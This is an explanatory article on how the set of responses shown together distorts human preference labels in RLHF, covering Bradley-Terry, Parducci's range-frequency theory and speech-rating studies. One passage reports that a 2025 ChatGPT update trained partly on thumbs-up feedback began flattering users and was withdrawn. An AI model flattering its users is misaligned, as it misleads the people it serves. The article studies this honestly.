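# How the items shown together bias human preference labels

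## How preference labels are collected and what training assumes about them

Developers use human judgements to train AI chat assistants through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person reads two or more answers to the same request and picks the best one, ranks them, or scores each one. The record of that judgement is a preference label. Developers use thousands of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would score an answer. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

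A judge usually sees an answer alongside others on the screen, after seeing more earlier in the session. All of these answers make up the presentation set. A set effect is a change in an answer's label caused by the other answers in the set. RLHF is vulnerable to set effects because its training data usually keeps the label but leaves out the rest of the set.

### From a judgement to a trained model

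*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early and much-copied case. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model produced several responses to each prompt in a pool of some 33,000, and contractors ranked the responses. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and one response and outputs a single number. Finally, the team trained the policy, the model meant to produce the answers. The policy responded to prompts, the reward model scored each response, and training made high-scoring kinds of response more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model.

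OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes similar training for ChatGPT models, except that the score combines reward signals from several sources.

The reward model has to score each response on its own, but the labeller judged it alongside others. Training therefore has to turn a comparative judgement into a score that holds without the other responses. How much information this loses depends partly on which responses the labeller saw together.

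### What raters see

The simplest format is a pair of responses. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from NVIDIA, annotators read two responses and compared them on a six-step scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better. They could also mark neither response as valid. At least three people judged each pair. The team kept the three judgements that agreed most, removed pairs where even those three differed widely, and ended with 40,476 samples.

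InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. A contractor first gave each response an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction or gave harmful advice. A second screen then showed all the responses to the prompt together, and the contractor sorted them from best to worst. The interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. The team used rankings to collect comparisons faster, since ranking four responses gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, minus any ties, which the team dropped before training.

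A simpler method than ranking is to ask annotators only for their favourite response. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected more than 233,000 comparisons by asking 3,603 annotators in five countries to pick one response out of four.

Raters can also score several responses on one screen. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 1,500 people wrote their own prompts, saw up to four responses from different language models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The interface dropped any model that failed or took longer than 30 seconds, so a slow server could change which responses a person compared. After the first turn, participants saw two responses from the model they had rated highest. These two responses were more alike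 than those in the first turn, and their scores were closer together.

Responses can also be rated one at a time, but these ratings may still involve comparison. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. The team had them score two responses to the same prompt in sequence so that a response they found much better would get a much higher score. A thumbs-up in ChatGPT is closer to a judgement of a single response. OpenAI added thumbs data as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update, which it withdrew within days because the model had started flattering its users. OpenAI thinks the user feedback probably amplified the problem.

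Pairs are still the most common format for preference data in 2026. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF and has written a textbook on it, reports in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone trains on pairwise data reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", and stores the ratings separately. The rating scales vary. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives evaluators two responses and a three-point scale that allows a tie. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) had people compare designs for phone screens on a four-point scale with no neutral option.

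Some projects still ask people to compare more than two responses at a time. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked four responses to each prompt. OpenAI used the results to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and did not present them as reward-model data. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) followed up in *CoVal*, where 982 people ranked three responses at a time, and then converted each ranking into pairwise comparisons. All of this comes from public work. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, calls the collection of human data one of the most opaque parts of the process, so nobody outside the large companies can say with much confidence what those companies' labelling screens look like now.

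### The formula that turns choices into scores

A click on the better of two responses isn't a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It supposes that every response has a score $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

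If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 2 would give 88%.

Training runs the formula backwards. The choices are known and the scores are not, so the procedure adjusts the reward model until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. For a single comparison, the quantity it tries to make small is

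$$-\log P(\text{chosen over rejected})$$

If the reward model gave A a 73% chance of being picked, this loss is 0.31 when the judge picks A and 1.31 when the judge picks B. The correction is also larger when the judge picks B.

Only the difference between two responses' scores matters here. Wang and colleagues point out in their HelpSteer2 work that adding any amount to the scores changes nothing, as long as every response to the same prompt gets the same amount. The InstructGPT team therefore had to set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged zero.

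The formula extends to a choice from any number of options. The denominator just takes in every option in the set $S$:

$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}}$$

Adding a third response, C, with a score of 0 changes the chances to about 67% for A, 24% for B and 9% for C. The chances of A and B fall by the same proportion, so the odds between them are still 2.72 to 1.

This property has a name, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. In words: the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. As a ratio, for any two sets $S$ and $T$ that both contain A and B,

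$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(B \mid S)} = \frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(B \mid T)} = e^{r_A - r_B}$$

Developers rely on IIA when they pool labels from different screens. If it holds, a pair taken from a ranking of nine responses carries the same information as the same pair shown alone, and the other seven responses can be discarded. If it fails, the two labels measure somewhat different things, and the reward model averages them because it has no means of distinguishing them.

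There are good reasons to doubt that people behave like this. According to Lambert, human preferences violate the conditions for representing them with a single number because they change over time, depend on context and framing, and in complex cases can be circular, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Experiments are needed to measure how large this problem is for AI responses.

A failure of IIA can also improve a label. Suppose a rater likes a confident answer about a drug dose, then reads a second answer that gives a different dose and cites a source. The rater checks the dose and marks the first answer down. Seeing the second answer changed the first answer's label for the better. The HelpSteer2 team hoped for this kind of effect when it showed each annotator two responses. A failure of IIA is a problem when the other items change a label without giving the rater any information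 about the response.

### Where the set disappears

The stored record can already omit the set of responses the rater saw. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual entry in a preference dataset as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. That entry does not record whether the rater saw two responses or nine. Some datasets keep this information. Kirk and colleagues count 27,172 interactions, each a human message with its full set of responses, and also 68,371 separate triples of message, response and score. Of these two forms, only the interactions allow someone training on the data to reconstruct what each participant was comparing.

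Even a complete record of the set of responses shown together doesn't help if the reward model has no input for that set, and the standard design has none. InstructGPT's team did keep the comparisons from each prompt together during training, because the pairs within one ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it fitted the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. But the model still computed each score from one prompt and one response. HelpSteer2's reward models learned to predict the ratings directly, without Bradley-Terry, and they too took one response at a time as input, although the annotator had set each rating with a second response in mind.

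Lambert notes that the label "chosen" often means only that an answer was better than the alternatives on the screen, and that all the answers shown may be wrong.

Survey researchers have known for decades that the choice of answer options can change what a poll seems to find, and Zhang and colleagues argue that preference learning has largely overlooked this. In their example, a person writes to a chatbot about a loss and would like a reply that draws on faith. If every candidate reply is secular, the data cannot show that preference. This problem comes from a missing response and is easy to confuse with a set effect, in which the responses shown would have been labelled differently beside other responses.

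### Order, membership and the session

A set effect has two parts. The order effect comes from the items' sequence and position, since raters may favor the item on the left or the one they read first. The membership effect comes from which items are in the set, regardless of how they are arranged.

The standard remedy for order effects is to shuffle the responses. If each response appears first about as often as it appears second, a bias towards the first position helps every response equally and averages out over many labels. Wang and colleagues checked the balance between positions in HelpSteer3-Preference. On their scale from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second much better), the average judgement was −0.003, which is very close to an even split.

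Shuffling responses doesn't change which ones are shown together, so if a weak response makes another look good, it does so in any order. High agreement between raters doesn't rule out this bias either. The HelpSteer3-Preference annotators agreed closely after filtering (0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect), but all the annotators of a given sample had seen the same two responses, so one response could have distorted everyone's view of the other.

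Showing only two responses removes interference from a third item on the screen, but pairs the rater judged earlier can still affect the label. In the study of phone-screen designs, 20 people each judged the same 600 pairs, so each had seen 599 others before the last one, though most of those who needed breaks spread the work over several sessions. In the dataset of Zhang and colleagues, the median annotator made 67 comparisons. The presentation set of a pair therefore includes the session in which it was judged. The session has less influence on a plain choice between two responses than on a scale rating, because "much better" requires a standard, and the rater may well take that standard from earlier pairs.

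Kirk and colleagues hid the slider's number from participants so that a score in one conversation would not influence scores in the next, an effect psychologists call anchoring. They evidently thought the risk was real, but they did not measure how strong the effect would have been.

### Three kinds of distortion

Suppose a rater who sees responses A and B alone gives them 5 and 4 out of 7. Among weak rivals the same two responses get 6 and 5. The scores have shifted and the order has survived. For a reward model that learns from pairs this shift is harmless, because A still beats B and Bradley-Terry ignores anything that moves both scores equally. For a reward model that learns to predict the ratings themselves, as HelpSteer2's did, both responses now look a full point better than they would have alone. (If the gap between the two changes as well, labels that record the strength of a preference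 also suffer.)

A reversal of order is more serious. If A beats B in one set but loses to B in another, rescaling the numbers cannot reconcile the two labels. Reversals affect every label format, including pairs.

In the remaining case the judges make no errors, so more careful judging would not help. The distortion enters when a model is fitted to their choices. Suppose again that 73% of judges prefer A to B, and that a near-duplicate of A is then added. No one's opinion of A and B changes, but the judges who prefer A split evenly between its two versions, about 36% each, while B keeps its 27%. The odds of A over B fall from 2.7:1 to less than 1.4:1. A reward model that assumes IIA will therefore estimate a much weaker preference for A, and with choices among four responses it can even reverse the preference.

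## Parducci's rating experiments and range-frequency theory

In the 1960s the American psychologist Allen Parducci ran some of the central experiments on how the other items in a set affect an item's rating. His range-frequency theory predicts how much the rating will shift when those other items change. The theory covers ratings rather than choices, and the shifts it describes do not change the order of items within a set.

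### What people rated

Parducci used stimuli simple enough to control completely. In a typical experiment of this kind, a person lifts a series of weights and rates each from 1 ("very light") to 7 ("very heavy"). The experimenter can change the lightest or heaviest weight, or keep both fixed and change how often light and heavy weights come up. A series of mostly light weights with a few heavy ones has a positive skew, and a series of mostly heavy weights has a negative skew. Different groups then rate the same medium weight as part of different series.

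People rate the same stimulus differently depending on how the series it appears in is skewed. In *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, Parducci brings together results from his own experiments and a few by other researchers. The experiments had between five and nine rating categories, so he converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. He then compared the average rating of one stimulus near the middle of each range under the two kinds of skew. The rating was always lower in the negatively skewed series, where most of the other stimuli were larger. In a 1960 experiment with numbers the difference was 0.42, equivalent to about two and a half points on a 1 to 7 scale. Squares of different sizes gave differences of 0.20 and 0.26 in 1963, and a later experiment on sweetness gave 0.31.

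In Parducci's 1968 experiment, participants turned over one of three cards on each trial, "won" the amount of money on it, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. All three cards carried the same amount. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, with the larger amounts coming up more often. The other group won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly the smaller amounts. Both groups averaged 14 cents a trial, but the average satisfaction was 4.5 in the first group and 3.4 in the second, where none of the 30 participants averaged as high as 4.5. Although the first group was more satisfied overall, it was less satisfied with a win near the middle of the range, by 0.11 on the 0 to 1 scale, because it usually won more than that.

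In all these experiments, the neighbouring items carry no information about the item being rated. For example, lifting a heavy weight gives a person no information about how heavy a light one is. The shifts in ratings are therefore the unhelpful kind of set effect.

### The range and frequency principles

Parducci explained the results as a compromise between two habits. Under the range principle, people divide the span between the smallest and largest items into equal parts, one for each category. Under the frequency principle, they try to use every category equally often. Both habits lead to the same ratings when the items are evenly spread, but not when most of the weights are light. Using the categories equally often then means spreading the light weights over several of them, which pushes a middling weight up the scale.

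For an item with value $s$ in a set of $N$ items, with ranks counted from 1 for the lowest, the two principles give

$$R = \frac{s - \min}{\max - \min} \qquad F = \frac{\text{rank} - 1}{N - 1}$$

The judgement is a weighted average of the two:

$$J = wR + (1-w)F$$

$R$, $F$ and $J$ all run from 0 to 1, so the rating on a 1 to 7 scale is $1 + 6J$. The weight $w$ is estimated from data. Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023), in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, cite a summary of earlier studies that puts it at about 0.5.

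The formula also explains the money experiment. Ranks are evenly spaced, so the average of $F$ is always 0.5, whatever the set. The average of $R$ depends on where the mean of the items falls relative to the midpoint of the range. Putting these together,

$$\bar{J} = 0.5 + w\,\frac{\text{mean} - \text{midpoint}}{\max - \min}$$

For wins between 1 and 21 cents, the midpoint is 11, the mean is 14 and the range is 20. With $w = 0.5$, the average judgement is 0.575, or a rating of about 4.5. For wins between 7 and 27 cents, the midpoint is 17 and the predicted rating is about 3.5. Parducci observed average ratings of 4.5 and 3.4.

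He also calculated that raising half of the happier group's 21-cent wins to 30 cents would lower their predicted average satisfaction to 4.0. The participants would win more money, but the other wins would look small next to 30 cents. By the same logic, one outstanding response on a labeller's screen should lower the ratings of the other responses shown with it.

### The same response in three sets

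Suppose AI responses have a true quality between 0 and 100, and take $w = 0.5$. A response of quality 60 appears with others of quality 20, 30, 40 and 100. It lies halfway along the range, so $R = 0.5$, and it ranks fourth of five, counting from the lowest, so $F = 0.75$. That makes $J = 0.625$ and the rating 4.75.

If an 80 and a 90 replace the 30 and the 40, the range stays the same, so $R$ is still 0.5. But the response is now second from the bottom, so $F$ drops to 0.25 and the rating is 3.25. In a narrower set of 55, 60, 70, 90 and 95, the response is again second from the bottom, but it is only an eighth of the way up the range, so its rating falls to about 2.1.

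| Set | Qualities | Predicted ratings, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Weak company | 20, 30, 40, **60**, 100 | 1, 2.1, 3.25, **4.75**, 7 |
| Strong company | 20, **60**, 80, 90, 100 | 1, **3.25**, 4.75, 5.9, 7 |
| Narrow range | 55, **60**, 70, 90, 95 | 1, **2.1**, 3.6, 5.9, 7 |

The order within each row is correct for any value of $w$. A better response has both a higher range value and a higher rank, so any weighted average of the two is also higher.

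Comparing ratings across rows is misleading. The 80 in strong company and the 60 in weak company both get 4.75, so anyone who pools the ratings will treat them as equal. The 70 in the narrow set gets only 3.6, below the 60 in weak company, although on this theory a rater who saw the two side by side would always rate the 70 higher.

The gaps between ratings are unreliable too, because they also depend on the other responses in the set. Both the weak and the strong set contain responses of quality 20, 60 and 100. In the weak set, the 60 is rated 3.75 points above the 20 and 2.25 points below the 100. In the strong set, it is rated 2.25 points above the 20 and 3.75 points below the 100.

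Subtracting each set's average rating makes the problem worse here, because strong items raise the set's average while lowering the rating of the 60. The average is 3.6 among weak items and 4.4 among strong ones. After subtraction, the 60 is 1.1 points above average among weak items and 1.1 below among strong ones, so the discrepancy grows from 1.5 points to more than 2.

Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, observed a false reversal of this sort with real people. They gave students a sheet with eleven squares of scattered dots, all visible at once. Six patterns, with 12 to 90 dots, were the same for everyone. The other five were light for some students and dark for others. In one version of the task, students estimated how dark each pattern was relative to the 12-dot pattern. The 27-dot pattern in the light set got higher estimates than the 40-dot pattern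 in the dark set, even though students within every group judged the 40-dot pattern darker. This is less strange given that, counting from the lightest, the 27-dot pattern was eighth of eleven in the light set and the 40-dot pattern was only fourth in the dark set.

Parducci had found that the effect weakens as the number of rating categories grows, but it was still large when Mellers and Birnbaum's students rated the patterns from 1 to 100.

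### Which training data suffers

If range-frequency theory fully described how items shown together affect judgments, choices and rankings made on one screen would not be biased by the other items, and this would include the InstructGPT contractors' sorted lists. The same contractors' 1 to 7 scores would still be unreliable for comparing responses between prompts, or between batches of responses to the same prompt.

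A reward model trained directly on the ratings is affected most. If the 60 appears once among weak responses and once among strong ones, the model gets the targets 4.75 and 3.25 for the same text, and its best prediction is near 4. This is tolerable if every response is shown with a random mix of others, which often isn't the case. When a developer collects ratings in rounds, with a better policy each time, later responses are shown with stronger ones, so a response of fixed quality gets a lower rating in each round. Filtering has the same weakness, since a rule that keeps every response rated 4 or more would keep the 60 when it appears among weak responses and discard it when it appears among strong ones.

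Margins computed from ratings are unreliable in the same way as the gaps in the table. Mellers and Birnbaum assume that a direct judgement such as "much better" also depends on context, in this case the spread of differences the person has been comparing. A labeller who has just seen twenty pairs with large differences may well call a moderate difference "slightly better".

Taken literally, the formula gives any two responses on a screen ratings of 1 and 7, however close they are in quality. Real raters don't do this, because they also compare the responses with things that aren't on the screen. Birnbaum and Rouvere asked people how happy they would be with salaries between $40,000 and $52,000, and full-time workers who earned more than $52,000 gave lower ratings than those who earned less. Average ratings also ran only from 1.6 to 5.6, where the simple formula predicts 1 to 7, as if people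 were reserving the extremes for salaries outside the list. For a labeller who sees one or two responses at a time, most of the context that affects ratings is probably earlier items in the session and chatbots the labeller has used before.

People may also settle on a scale quickly. In *Early impressions count*, Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026) had 27 people sort 30 whole numbers, shown one at a time, into five ordered bins. The average number in each bin was about the same after five trials as after thirty. The screen displayed a running average for each bin, which may have helped people stay consistent, so for labelling the result suggests at most that the first few responses in a session could have an outsized influence on later ratings.

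### Rival explanations

Several theories predict that the rating of 60 will fall when the item is shown with better ones. Distinguishing between these theories requires experiments that change one property of the set and hold the others constant.

Parducci set out to replace adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson proposed in 1947. In Helson's theory, people average everything relevant they have encountered, including things they remember from before the experiment, into a single neutral point and judge each item against it. In decision by sampling, a theory from 2006, people instead draw a sample of comparable items from memory and from what is in front of them, and judge an item only by its rank in that sample. This is equivalent to setting $w$ to 0 in Parducci's formula.

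Divisive normalisation comes from neuroscience. In its simplest form, the brain's response to an item is the item's value divided by the total for everything in view, plus a constant $c$:

$$V_i = \frac{s_i}{c + \sum_j s_j}$$

A bigger total means a weaker response to each item, so the 60 again loses value in strong company.

Birnbaum and Rouvere tested six theories, including adaptation level and decision by sampling. Participants read a list of what 22 equally qualified people earned for the same job, and rated how happy they would be with each salary. The two versions of the list both ran from $40,000 to $52,000 and shared seven salaries, but the rest were clustered in different places. A salary of $46,000 was fourteenth from the bottom in one list and ninth in the other. The list that ranked it higher also had a slightly higher average, so participants should rate $46,000 higher in that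 list if they judge by rank, but no higher if they judge against the average. They rated it higher. At $42,000 and $50,000 they gave lower ratings in that list, as the ranks predict, so the two curves of ratings crossed twice.

A theory that uses only the average can't produce two crossings. Neither could the three theories in the test that summarise a set by its average together with its spread or endpoints. Birnbaum and Rouvere did not include divisive normalisation, but its simplest form can't produce two crossings either, because it divides every salary on a list by the same number, so one list's curve should lie above the other's at every salary.

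Their other experiment kept the ranks of thirteen salaries fixed but varied the lowest salary in the list ($26,000 or $40,000) and the highest ($52,000 or $70,000). The thirteen salaries got their highest ratings in the list from $26,000 to $52,000 and their lowest in the list from $40,000 to $70,000, whereas decision by sampling, at least in its original form, predicts no change. Of the six theories, only range-frequency theory fitted the results of both experiments.

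Parducci's money experiment is also hard to explain with a theory of pure rank. *Being paid relatively well most of the time* (2016) points out that such a theory predicts the same average satisfaction however the payments are skewed, but Parducci's two groups differed by a full point.

In the salary experiment with the double crossing, Birnbaum and Rouvere analysed 104 of the 325 participants separately because their answers followed unusual patterns. Of these, 34 had given every salary the lowest rating, and some of them commented that nobody could live on so little. This weakens the salary evidence, because the comparison of theories covers only people whose ratings responded to the list in the ordinary way. Adaptation-level theory also has some support from *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* (2018), which reports one shift that fits it and another that depends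 on how spread out the items are.

The choice of theory affects what a developer should worry about. Suppose a 70 replaces the 100, the best response in the mostly weak set. The 60 keeps its rank, so decision by sampling predicts that its rating stays at 5.5, while range-frequency theory predicts a rise from 4.75 to 5.65. If Parducci is right, a single extreme response can rescale the ratings for a whole screen, and a developer would need more than a record of each response's rank to correct for it.

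### Perception or use of the scale

When an item gets a lower rating alongside different items, it might seem worse to the rater, or it might seem just as good and the rater is using the numbers differently. If only the use of the scale shifts, developers can avoid the distortion by asking for comparisons instead of ratings. If the other items change how good a response seems, comparisons may be distorted too.

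Single ratings can't settle this because they reflect both the impression and the number the person chooses for it. Mellers and Birnbaum therefore had another 80 students judge the dot patterns in pairs, giving either the difference or the ratio in darkness. If the rest of the set had changed how dark the patterns looked, the earlier single ratings implied that students with the mostly light set would see a bigger difference between 12 and 18 dots than between 60 and 90, and that students with the mostly dark set would see the opposite. Instead, the differences came out in nearly the same order in both groups. Mellers and Birnbaum concluded that the patterns had looked the same to everyone, but that the set had changed how students used the scale.

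Experiments with printed numbers support the same conclusion. *Judgments of Differences and Ratios of Numerals* (Rose and Birnbaum, 1975) describes an earlier study in which people rated numerals from 108 to 992, presented in varying distributions. Parducci's summary gives a shift of 0.21 for that study. The numeral 500 is unlikely to look bigger in one list than in another.

Other results are harder to explain by a drift in what category labels mean. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025), people judged the similarity of colours without sorting them into categories, so no labels could have drifted in meaning. Perceived similarity still changed when 90% of the colours came from one category instead of half. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* reports that the values people remembered depended on how densely packed the values in the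 set were. That could matter for labellers, who often have to remember one long answer while reading the next.

Mellers and Birnbaum found an exception of their own, which may be their most relevant result for AI responses. They asked 157 students to compare the darkness of a dot pattern with the size of a circle. This time the other items shown did change the underlying values: a 27-dot pattern had a higher value when most of the other patterns were lighter. They proposed that people who compare unlike things first judge each one against others of its kind. To decide whether a punishment fits a crime, for example, a person compares the punishment with other punishments and the crime with other crimes.

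Labellers often have to choose between an answer that is more accurate and one that is warmer. Suppose answer A has accuracy 80 and warmth 40, answer B has 60 for both, and a labeller adds up each answer's range values on the two qualities. In a set where accuracy runs from 60 to 80 and warmth from 0 to 100, A totals 1.4 and B totals 0.6. In a set where accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and warmth from 40 to 60, A totals 0.8 and B totals 1.6, so the preference reverses although neither answer has changed. Parducci's formula can't produce a reversal on a single quality, but it can when people apply it to two qualities separately and add the results. The dot experiments don't establish that labellers judge text this way. If they do, switching from ratings to pairwise choices would not be enough to protect the training data.

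## Synthetic voices that scored lower in better company

Rating synthetic speech is more like labelling AI preferences than judging dots or salaries is. Listeners rate the output of competing systems, and a voice, like a chatbot's answer, can be good in one respect and bad in another. The field's standard measure is the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings for each system. Listeners hear one recording at a time and rate it from 1 to 5.

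Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured how much a voice's mean opinion score depends on the other systems in the test. They were looking for range-equalising bias, the tendency of listeners to use the whole scale however good or bad the samples are. This is close to Parducci's range principle. If listeners do this, a test of only excellent voices will still produce some low ratings.

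### Five listening tests

Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, had already compared 187 systems in one listening test. Most were entries in two recurring contests, the Blizzard Challenge for text-to-speech and the Voice Conversion Challenge for turning one speaker's voice into another's. Recordings of real people also counted as systems. Each of the 304 Japanese listeners rated one sample from every system, so everyone heard the full range of quality.

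For the 2023 study, the two researchers ranked the systems by those scores and ran new tests with only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11. They reused the same 32 recordings per system and recruited 200 native English speakers, each for only one test. Each time they halved the number of systems, they doubled the number of samples per system, so everyone still heard about 180 samples. The instructions asked listeners to rate each voice's overall quality from "very bad" to "very good" and described every voice as computer-generated, although five of the top 11 "systems" were human recordings.

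Listeners heard the samples one at a time, so the presentation set was the whole session. Any effect of the set had to come from what listeners remembered of it.

| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Largest fall from original score | Significant differences among the top 11 | Rank correlation with original test, top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 304 | – | 2 | – |
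| 93 | 64 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.31 |

BC2011-G, an entry from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge, fell the most. It scored 4.12 in the original test, the highest score that year, but about 2.8 in the narrowest test, a drop of 1.28 points from just above "good" to just below "fair".

In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any sample from the top 11 systems, but when listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s. The systems near the bottom of each narrower set tended to lose the most points, while a few of the best gained slightly. The biggest gain was 0.15 points, for recordings of a professional audiobook reader.

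Listeners only partly stretched their ratings to fill the scale. Cooper and Yamagishi point out that high ratings were still more common than low ones in the narrow tests, although these listeners had never heard the bad systems. This skew alone is weak evidence of an absolute sense of quality, since a set with most of its voices near the top of its range would produce the same pattern under the range principle. BC2011-G's score of 2.8 is stronger evidence. It was the worst system in its test, so listeners who judged only by the range in front of them should have put it much closer to 1. The actual listeners presumably also compared it with voices they had heard elsewhere.

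### What a narrow set gains and loses

In a test of 187 systems, listeners need the bottom of the scale for the very bad voices, so the good ones cluster at 4 and 5. Without the bad voices, listeners can use the lower scores to separate good from very good. Of the 55 possible pairs among the top 11 systems, only 2 showed a statistically significant difference in the original test, compared with 25 in the test with the narrowest range of quality.

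More ratings can't explain all of this. The test of 93 systems collected fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original and still found 11 significant differences among the same 11 systems.

The count of 25 may be somewhat too high, though. In the narrowest test, 24 people gave all 384 ratings of each system, and 16 ratings from one person provide less information than 16 from different people. Cooper and Yamagishi corrected for the number of comparisons, but don't say whether the correction covered every pair in a test or only these 55. Correcting for every pair would make significance much harder to reach in the original test, which had 17,391 pairs.

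They advise keeping the range of quality small when the aim is to separate similar systems. The drawback, as range-frequency theory predicts, is that a system rated 2.8 among 11 excellent voices is very different from one rated 2.8 among 187 mixed voices.

Labelling screens for AI responses are often narrow in this sense, because the responses come from one model answering one prompt. That should help raters notice small differences between them.

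### Whether the order changed

The low rank correlation in the table's last column, 0.31, is weak evidence of reversals. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the systems in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The original test had hardly separated these 11 systems, so much of their order was probably chance. The two pairs that did differ significantly in that test kept their order in the new tests, and all the systems that swapped places had been statistically indistinguishable.

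The original ranking correlated at 0.83 with the test of 93 systems, so chance in that ranking isn't the full explanation. The narrowest test had only 24 listeners, so personal taste in voices could have affected the results more. People may also attend to different qualities once every voice is good, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

A later contest gives some support to the less dramatic reading. In *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), teams built models to predict the ratings from the 46-system and 23-system tests. The organisers supplied no ratings from narrow tests for training and pointed teams to the original ratings. A baseline model trained on those original ratings was off by about one point in the 46-system test. Its rank correlation with the listeners' ratings was 0.75 in that test and 0.61 in the 23-system test.

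One of the leading entries reached 0.95 on the 23 systems, and its makers reported training only on the data provided. The original human scores themselves reached only 0.70 on the same systems, according to a rival team, Baba, Nakata and colleagues (2024), in *The T05 System for The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024*. If the makers' account is right, the original ratings already contained most of the information needed to recover the new order, and a model could extract it by smoothing out the noise. That would be hard to explain if narrowing the set had really reversed people's preferences. (Some caution is reasonable here. The new ratings were already public, although the organisers didn't tell the teams that the contest used them.)

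### How much of the fall comes from the set

Cooper and Yamagishi didn't repeat the 187-system test with English speakers, so both the set of systems and the listeners differ in every comparison with the original scores. The largest fall in score was about a point at every level of narrowing, even in the test of 93 systems, which narrowed the set the least. This would be expected if part of the fall came from the new listeners.

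The earlier paper cites very strong correlations between Japanese and English listeners in a previous contest, but two groups can rank voices in the same order even if one gives higher scores. *MOS-Bias* (2026) found small differences between men and women in this dataset, averaging 0.17 points on the worst samples and 0.03 on the best. Native language could matter more than gender for judging an English voice.

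Comparing the new tests with each other avoids the problem, since all their listeners were native English speakers. BC2011-G scored 0.89 points below its original score among 23 systems and 1.28 below among 11, so its score was about 0.4 points lower in the narrower set. This is the most extreme case, and it was measured on small groups of listeners. The effect on a typical system is probably smaller.

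Choosing the subsets by original score causes another problem, because some systems will have made the top 11 partly by luck, and their scores should fall on any retest. Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that the original ranking of BC2011-G was unreliable. But luck in individual ratings can't account for its fall of 1.28, because an average of 304 ratings on a five-point scale has a standard error of at most about 0.11. It is more plausible that there was something odd about how the first group of listeners heard that voice.

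Baba and colleagues collected new ratings of roughly the top half, with 95 systems and 304 listeners. They used these ratings and several other datasets to train a model that predicts the scores listeners would give in a listening test, given the test's name. When they used the model to predict the 46-system results, its typical error on a system's score was about 0.7 points with the original test's name and about 0.2 with the top-half test's name. The rank correlation was 0.92 with either name.

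The unchanged ranking is not very informative, because the label enters the model's final step as a single number and can do little except move all the predictions up or down together. But this uniform shift removed most of the error, so the gap between wide and narrow tests was mostly a distortion that preserves order. A developer who knows which test a score came from can correct much of that distortion.

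### Old systems beside new ones

Adding better systems to a test has a similar effect to removing worse ones. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had people rate representative systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge alongside four modern neural ones. The older systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. They kept their order, but the difference between two of them was no longer significant, perhaps because the newer voices brought their scores closer together at the lower end of the scale.

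Those two tests were nine years apart, and listeners had become used to better synthetic voices in daily life. The scores could therefore have fallen because of the modern systems in the session, higher expectations, or both. The three researchers later ran four experiments based on the same contest. *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from ADAPT, the research centre where two of them work, reports that the presence of both better and worse systems affected the scores.

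Smaller changes to the comparison also have this effect. In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) had listeners rate codecs (programs that compress speech), each beside fixed reference items. When they replaced the low-quality reference with a better one, the codecs' scores fell and some differences between them became clearer.

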